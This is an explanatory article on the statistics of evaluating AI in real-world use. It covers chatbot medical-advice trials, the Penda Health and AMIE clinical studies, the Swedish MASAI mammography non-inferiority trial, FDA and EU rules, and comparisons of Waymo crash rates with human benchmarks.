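As when two language models take the same benchmark, differences in difficulty largely cancel out in comparisons between groups. What doesn't cancel out is variation in the effect of the chatbot, which might be harmful for headaches and helpful for hay fever. A mixed model of the kind NIST uses for benchmark questions can include this variation. On the scale of the logarithm of the odds ratio, the standard error becomes approximately:

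SE = √(0.098² + τ²/10)

The 0.098 is the standard error implied by the published interval, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across scenarios. The table shows the results for assumed values of τ. An odds ratio above 1 means the control group did better.

| τ | Odds ratio in the middle two-thirds of scenarios | 95% interval for the average scenario | 95% interval for one new scenario |
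|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.76 in all | 1.45 to 2.13 | 1.45 to 2.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 to 2.38 | 1.29 to 2.40 | 0.84 to 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 to 2.90 | 1.16 to 2.68 | 0.53 to 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 to 3.92 | 0.95 to 3.25 | 0.26 to 11.9 |

The conclusion that chatbot users did worse on average holds under moderate variation but fails once τ exceeds about 0.73. A forecast for one new condition is much less certain. Even with τ at 0.3, its interval includes both a benefit from using the chatbot and considerable harm. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can estimate τ instead of assuming it.

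Large variation between cases is quite plausible. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it (adjusted odds ratio 7.0, 95% interval 3.8 to 14.4). In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% with the model and 0% without it. The overall percentages are consistent with each student having diagnosed three cases. If so, the combined rates for the other two cases were about 74% with the model and 49% without it, and leaving out the blood-vessel case would cut the unadjusted odds ratio from about 7 to about 3.

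Using more scenarios would have made the Oxford result more general without extra participants. With 100 scenarios, six responses per scenario in each group, and a τ of 0.5, the interval for the average would be about 1.41 to 2.19, almost as narrow as the published one. Doctors would have had to write and check 90 more scenarios.

These intervals do not account for the doctors' choice of scenarios. The doctors picked common conditions whose symptoms can be described without specialised terms, and revised the scenarios until the right action was clear to a professional. Results may differ for rare diseases and ambiguous symptoms, perhaps in favour of chatbots, since people are less likely to already know about a rare disease.

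### Acting a patient, with 2024 models

The participants were not ill but acting out written scenarios, so they couldn't notice a new symptom or answer a question the text didn't cover, and they had little at stake beyond £2.25. Real patients have more reason to type carefully and press for a clear answer, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say which way this biased the results. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend more realistic tests once systems succeed on these.

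The claim also depends on the control group, many of whom visited the NHS website, a free and well-edited source. Chatbots might compare better in a country without a similar site. The comparison dates from 2024, when AI summaries in search results were still uncommon. A control group searching the web today would probably read a lot of AI output.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, more than a year before publication, and several generations of newer models have been released since. Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, concluded in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." The trial supports the narrower claim that three models from 2024 did not help members of the public with ten common problems.

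Newer models do better when tested alone. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that on 61 clinical cases, GPT-4o was correct about 57% of the time and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, more than 80%. But in the Oxford trial, the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Most failures there occurred in the conversations with users, and a better score on complete cases doesn't show whether those conversations have improved.

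### When the user is a clinician

A trained user should be better at describing the case and judging the advice, the two steps that went wrong in Oxford. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested this on a large scale. Its software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light is advisory, and a red light opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, though the clinician still makes every decision.

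*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). Allowing for differences between clinicians hardly changed either estimate.

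The raters saw only what the clinicians had written down, so they could have mistaken more thorough notes for better care. They also agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If those disagreements are random, they make a real effect look smaller, while better notes could make it look larger. The intervals don't account for either problem. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

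The result also depends on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, when clinicians had the software but little encouragement to use it, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not statistically significant. The larger reductions came after Penda made the software faster and started coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. A clinic that installed the software without those measures might not see the same reductions.

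Patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

In a separate randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 Penda patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

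The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted estimate favours the tool, probably because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, and another contributed 329 and 24. Adjusting for this is sensible, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is fragile, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

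The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. Its planners had aimed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. To allow for similar outcomes among patients of the same clinician, they assumed a design effect of 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones. With about 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.006 between the outcomes of a clinician's patients produces a design effect of this size. Detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

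As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records (odds ratios of about 1.7 for both). They also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%, and the reviewers considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28%. Here too, users often did not fully follow good advice, even though they had medical training.

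### AMIE and real patients

Google designed its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to avoid the first kind of loss. It interviews the patient, tracks what information is still missing and checks its summary with the patient before suggesting a diagnosis. Most tests have used actors or scripted cases. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE was non-inferior to 21 primary care doctors in 100 simulated cases, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

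Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched the conversation live. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records. For the 98 patients who kept their appointment, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis or close match was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55 (56%).

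With 98 patients, the Wilson interval for the 90% is about 82% to 94%. The patients' own doctors could read AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases. After 50 conversations the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 90% covers two versions of the system.

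The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which by the zero-failure bound is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The result is weak evidence about how AMIE would handle an emergency such as a stroke, because clinic staff had already screened emergencies out. The study also excluded mental health problems, known pregnancies and patients who had only a phone to chat on. The participants accounted for about 7% of the clinic's urgent care visits in that period.

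### Whether the gap has narrowed

AMIE's 90% corresponds to the middle stage of the Oxford trial, in which the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. The higher figure suggests that a newer system that asks questions can get much more of the necessary information from people, but the patients, conditions and scoring were too different for a direct comparison. The Boston study did not test the later stage, in which participants in the Oxford trial failed to pick out the right suggestion. Every patient in Boston had an appointment with a clinician, so Brodeur and colleagues did not measure what patients would have concluded or done alone. The study also had no comparison group without AMIE.

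Larger studies of newer systems address other questions. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 people each talked to one of five experimental agents. Every group used AI, so the study can show which agent works best but not whether any of them is better than a web search. A nationwide randomised study of conversational AI by Google and Included Health, a US provider of online care, was still under way when Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* appeared.

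No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with 2026 models. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, so much of the randomised evidence on medical advice from AI concerns a single family of models that is now old. A repeat would not be expensive by medical standards, since payments to the original trial's 1,298 participants totalled less than £3,000. Researchers have also run similar trials to measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks.

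## Breast-cancer screening: a randomised trial in routine care

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers tested AI on women attending routine breast screening, rather than on people acting out illnesses as in the Oxford chatbot trial. They followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms (breast X-rays). When the final results appeared in early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

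### How the AI sorted the images

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes up a lot of specialist time. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), describes a plan to reduce that work with AI. A program called Transpara gave each examination a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were expected to make up about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the score and the program's marks on suspicious spots. If a woman's risk was in the top 1%, they recalled her for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

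This design largely determines the reduction in readings. A hundred women need 200 readings under the standard method. With AI, 90 of them need one reading and ten need two, for a total of 110, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction in readings was 44.2%. The reduction in hours may differ, because a radiologist may spend longer on a suspicious image than on a clear one.

The performance claim is therefore about a way of working in which radiologists still made every decision. Neither the women nor the nurses who took the images knew which group a woman was in. The radiologists did know, so they could have read the images more or less carefully because the AI was there.

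### Cancers found and cancers missed

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report this outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

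| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

Radiologists using AI found about one more cancer for every 700 women screened, with no loss of specificity. In an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was also higher with AI (6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

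Because the trial assigned women to a method at random, any differences between the two groups in age, risk or anything else should be due to chance. Studies without randomisation, such as comparisons of driverless taxis with human drivers, have to adjust for differences between their groups and may miss some. The final MASAI analysis also left out only 19 women, so it had hardly any of the missing results that complicated the eye-disease studies.

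### How a non-inferiority test works

The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI does not increase interval cancers by more than a preset margin, rather than to prove that AI reduces them. The test has three steps.

1. **Choose the margin.** The registration counts the trial as a success if the interval-cancer rate with AI is at most 20% higher than without it, so the ratio of the two rates must be no more than 1.20.
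2. **Estimate the ratio and its confidence interval.** The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. For rare events in groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.151. The 95% interval is 0.88 multiplied and divided by e^(1.96 × 0.151), which gives 0.65 to 1.18, as published.
3. **Compare the unfavourable end of the interval with the margin.** The upper limit is 1.18, which is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading is non-inferior.

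If the true ratio were 1.20, a result at least this favourable would occur about 2% of the time. The p-value of 0.41 that Gommers and colleagues report comes from a different test, of whether the two rates differ at all.

The registration justifies the 20% margin by "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload", so the margin is a judgement about how much possible harm is acceptable in exchange for fewer readings. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase is 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or about one more per 2,800. Someone who thinks a screening programme should risk an increase of at most 10% would conclude from the same data that the trial had not shown enough, because 1.18 is well above 1.10. Margins can also compound: if each new product only has to be within 20% of the one before, three replacements in a row could raise the rate by 73% without any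 of them failing its test.

MASAI showed non-inferiority only narrowly. By the calculation in step 2, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have moved the upper limit to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. If the two methods were exactly equal, with 93 interval cancers expected in each group, a trial of this size would have only about a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority, because the observed ratio would have to be 0.90 or lower. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than half a million women. MASAI passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group, either by luck or because the AI method is better.

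### Why "no significant difference" is a weaker finding

"No significant difference" does not mean "about the same", though people often read it that way. The table shows why. The first row is MASAI and the other three are invented.

| Trial | Ratio (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) | No | Yes |
| A tenth of the size, nine interval cancers in each group | 1.00 (0.40–2.52) | No | No |
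| Far larger, AI slightly worse | 1.10 (1.05–1.15) | Yes | Yes |
| Far larger, AI clearly better | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) | Yes | Yes |

In the second trial the two groups have identical results, so there is no significant difference, yet the data are compatible with AI being two and a half times as bad as standard reading. Any trial can produce "no significant difference" if it is small enough, but non-inferiority gets harder to show as a trial shrinks, because the confidence interval widens past the margin. In the third trial, by contrast, AI is demonstrably worse, but by an amount the planners had decided to tolerate.

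Careless conduct can make non-inferiority easier to prove. If some women assigned to AI had received standard reading by mistake, the two groups' results would have looked more alike. In a trial meant to prove a benefit, the same mistake would make the benefit harder to show.

The registration had a separate rule for superiority, which required the interval-cancer rate to be significantly lower, both statistically and clinically. MASAI did not meet it. Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, nevertheless claims a 12% reduction in interval cancers in the headline of *MASAI RCT*. That is the point estimate, and its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, write that the study "was not powered to show superiority". The same caution applies to the fall in more aggressive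 types of interval cancer, from 59 to 43, which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive. A rough confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups is 0.49 to 1.08.

### Detection, interval cancers and deaths

The detection result is statistically much stronger than the interval-cancer result, since its whole confidence interval is above 1. But detection is a weaker endpoint, because finding more cancers matters only if it leads to fewer women becoming seriously ill or dying.

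The difficulty is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Nobody can tell at the time which cancers these are, so doctors treat them like the others, and the women have surgery or radiotherapy they don't need. Suppose a new method found the same dangerous cancers as standard reading, plus 1.4 harmless ones per 1,000 women. The detection rate would rise from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, as it did in MASAI, without benefiting anyone.

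Overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers detected divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. In the imaginary case where all the extra cancers are harmless, sensitivity would still rise from 74% to 78%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in MASAI's sensitivity could in principle have come from overdiagnosis, and the rest depends on the fall in interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

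Interval cancers are a better endpoint because most were found through symptoms, and overdiagnosis cannot reduce their number. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening round. They could be slow-growing tumours that the AI helped to find a round early, which may be a real benefit, or they could be overdiagnosis. Results from the next round would help distinguish the two, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group, but MASAI covered a single round.

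*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. This makes large-scale overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a small invasive tumour may also grow too slowly to cause harm.

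Interval cancers are also an imperfect outcome measure. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied the earlier mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. Radiologists who re-examined the images saw nothing abnormal in 82 cases (68.9%) and classed the other 37 as potentially missed. If Sweden is similar, radiologists could have seen signs of only about a third of interval cancers, and the rest add noise to a comparison of reading methods. AI may detect signs that radiologists can't, so it might prevent more than a third. A count of interval cancers also gives a cancer caught early enough to cure the same weight as a fatal one.

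Comparing deaths from breast cancer would settle most of this, because treating harmless tumours does not prevent deaths. Sánchez points out that neither deaths nor overdiagnosis was an endpoint in any of the three MASAI analyses. Deaths are rarer than interval cancers and can occur many years after diagnosis, so a trial large enough to compare them would probably report its results after the software had gone out of use. Interval cancers seem a sensible compromise, as long as nobody describes the result as lives saved.

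There is less evidence for other uses of AI in screening. Sánchez also describes a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in growths under 10 millimetres, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people developed cancer.

### Testing accuracy against a threshold

The IDx-DR eye software got its licence on the evidence of a trial that had no control group and only checked accuracy against preset thresholds. That trial needed about 900 people, compared with 106,000 in the breast-screening trial, and did not require a two-year wait for the outcome.

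Such a study can show that software recognises a disease well enough, but not whether patients do better than they would have without it. That also depends on what happens after the result, for instance whether a person told to see a specialist goes. Nor does testing against a fixed threshold show how the existing service would have scored. A sensitivity of 87% might be a great improvement in a town where most people with diabetes never have their eyes checked, but worse than what a town with a good screening service already has.

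A later study in Thailand shows what can go wrong when such a program is used in clinics. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed nurses at 11 clinics using Google's own retinopathy program. They reported in 2020 that 393 of the 1,838 images from the first six months (21%) were not good enough for the program to grade. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients without a grade were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey. In the IDx-DR trial, images were too poor to grade for less than 4% of people.

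Accuracy figures usually leave out ungraded images. Suppose a program catches 90% of disease in the images it can grade, a fifth of patients get no grade, and half of those patients never see a specialist. The service then catches 82% of disease (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), even if the specialists miss nothing. A trial like MASAI captures such losses because its results include everyone assigned to each method.

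### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the main document on this kind of evidence is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft and whose recommendations are not binding. Finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

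The draft covers much of what makes an accuracy study strong. The FDA wants developers to set success criteria in advance and justify them clinically, state their hypotheses, and explain why the sample is large enough. Test data should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from entirely different clinics, and the people building the model should not have access to the test data. Developers should also describe the uncertainty in whatever they treat as the right answer, and report results by sex, age, race, clinic and equipment.

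Claims about a particular group need a large enough sample of that group. In MASAI, sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without it. Under the draft, a company would need a subgroup big enough to demonstrate this difference if it wanted to advertise it, but not if it only reported it. An accuracy study like IDx-DR's could probably satisfy most of these recommendations. The FDA is further behind on chatbots and other generative AI. In a discussion paper issued in August, it asked how it should evaluate them (FDA, 2026).

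Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It does not set a minimum or require a confidence interval. A provider could declare "sensitivity 80.5%" based on MASAI, although that figure is for Swedish radiologists working with the software, not for the software alone.

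Makers of medical devices do not yet have to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those rules. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than the original one. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a December 2025 proposal by the European Commission to limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. The July amendments did not make that change, so as the law stands, the requirements will apply to devices directly. Until August 2028, Europe's existing medical device rules govern what evidence a manufacturer needs.

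### One product, one country, one version

MASAI is about as good as evidence on medical AI gets, but it covers a narrow set of conditions. Hall lists the limits that Gommers and colleagues acknowledge, which are that the trial used one make of mammography machine and one AI program, covered one round of screening, and had no data on race or ethnicity. The women came from four sites, all in Sweden. The published interval accounts for chance in which women were assigned to each group, but not for variation between sites, which was large for the sepsis alerts.

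Studies elsewhere give some reassurance on detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens when Denmark's programme introduced AI, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. These results also don't measure interval cancers.

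The trial's results depend on the readers as well as the software. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience. About nine in ten women in the AI group had only one human reader, so catching what the program missed depended on that person. Sánchez describes a reading experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Less experienced readers might rely more on the AI's score.

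Doctors' skills may also fade as they use AI. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a trial that recruited for 20 months could easily miss such an effect if it takes years to develop.

The radiologists in MASAI used Transpara version 1.7.0, and more than three years passed between the last woman's enrolment and the final results. Developers normally release new versions in that time. Under final FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes authorised along with the original device (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The manufacturer sets out in the plan how it will test each change, and updates that follow the plan don't need a new application.

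Repeating a trial of 106,000 women for every update isn't feasible, but a developer could run each new version on the stored MASAI mammograms. This would show whether the new version still gives a score of 10 to the cancers that radiologists found, whether it gives that score to more of the women who later had interval cancers, and how many examinations it puts in the top group. If an update put 20% of examinations there instead of 10%, the saving in readings would drop from 45% to 40%. The stored images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores and marks. If the new version flags a woman in whom no one ever found cancer, the records also can't show whether it is wrong or has detected a tumour that hasn't been diagnosed yet.

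## Driverless taxis: crash rates over millions of miles

Claims that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers rest on comparing crash rates, because nobody assigns journeys at random to one or the other the way the MASAI researchers assigned women to different methods of reading mammograms. Researchers divide the taxis' crashes by their miles and compare the result with the same figure for people driving in the same places. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

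### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, they started from the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would complete M million miles without a death with probability e^(−0.0109M). Setting this to 5%, as for the zero-failure bound, gives:

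M = ln(20) / 0.0109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Doing so without a death would show only that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars had the human death rate, because the relative margin of error on a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k, which falls to 20% at about 96 deaths.

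Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, with at least one death. Crashes that injure someone are more than a hundred times as common as fatal ones, so evidence about them builds up much faster.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles accounted for 89% of those miles, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

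| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Crash rates include crashes regardless of who caused them or who was hurt. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which, according to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian and then swerved across the road into a Waymo. The rates for human drivers also include crashes that the driver did equally little to cause.

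The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. In front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, they had 88 against 169, only 48% fewer.

### Intervals for a handful of crashes

If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing exactly k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. An exact 95% interval for m runs between the two values at which the observed count would be just barely surprising. For Waymo's three serious crashes, those values solve:

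- upper end: e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, so m = 8.77
- lower end: 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.025, so m = 0.62

Dividing both by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives 15% and 1% of the human rate, a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

This treats the human rate as known exactly, which is nearly true because that rate has little sampling error. The standard error in the MASAI trial, √(1/82 + 1/93), depended on both groups' counts. Human drivers in a large city have thousands of crashes a year, so their term is close to zero and the precision depends almost entirely on the taxi fleet's count. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than expected. The difference would be statistically significant even if the human benchmark covered only 10 million miles, and extending the benchmark beyond 100 million miles hardly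 narrows the interval.

More driving has made the estimate for serious crashes much more precise. The first row below comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the later percentages come from successive updates, including Waymo (2026) for March. The last three intervals use the exact calculation above.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer serious crashes | 95% interval |
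|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's count of serious crashes was already three in December, so its cars drove another 100 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Some of the difference is probably luck, since at Waymo's own earlier rate, a stretch that long without a serious crash would happen about one time in six.

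The count may also rise. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it has the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a filing about a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which an SUV ran into a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. If that crash is not yet among the three, adding it would change the result to 93% fewer, with an interval of 82% to 98%.

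### Building the human benchmark

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that 58 is the wrong number to compare with, since it depends on several choices about which human crashes and miles to use. Researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and elsewhere have agreed on a checklist of good practice for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Most of it concerns making the human and driverless crash rates comparable.

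Where the cars drive matters most when comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, weighting each part of a county by its share of Waymo's own driving. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8, but a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 4.8.

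An independent study by IIHS, a research body that insurers fund, shows the effect of this choice. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used whole urban areas instead of weighting by neighbourhood. The table compares the human injury-crash rates from this study and from Waymo, after removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS |
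|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two rates agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, with the same adjustment for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's reduction there from 90% to 64% and its overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Waymo's figure is probably fairer, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo hardly drove in those years. But the choice between the two San Francisco rates changes the overall result by more than its sampling error.

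Both benchmarks leave out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them for most of the period. Motorways account for 22% of human drivers' crashes in the areas where IIHS collected its data.

Unreported crashes are harder to deal with. Federal rules have required Waymo to report even trivial contacts, and in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate from police reports by 0.68. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the rate of underreporting may differ between cities and that no simple confidence interval exists for it. Waymo doesn't adjust its figures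 for airbags and serious injuries for underreporting, so if anything they understate the human rate.

The last mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts its own vehicles, so the figure for human drivers must count vehicles too. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower number would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

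### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues adjusted for unreported crashes by lowering the driverless count instead of raising the human count. They removed the driverless crashes that people wouldn't have reported.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736. The researchers then read each narrative and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the car. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

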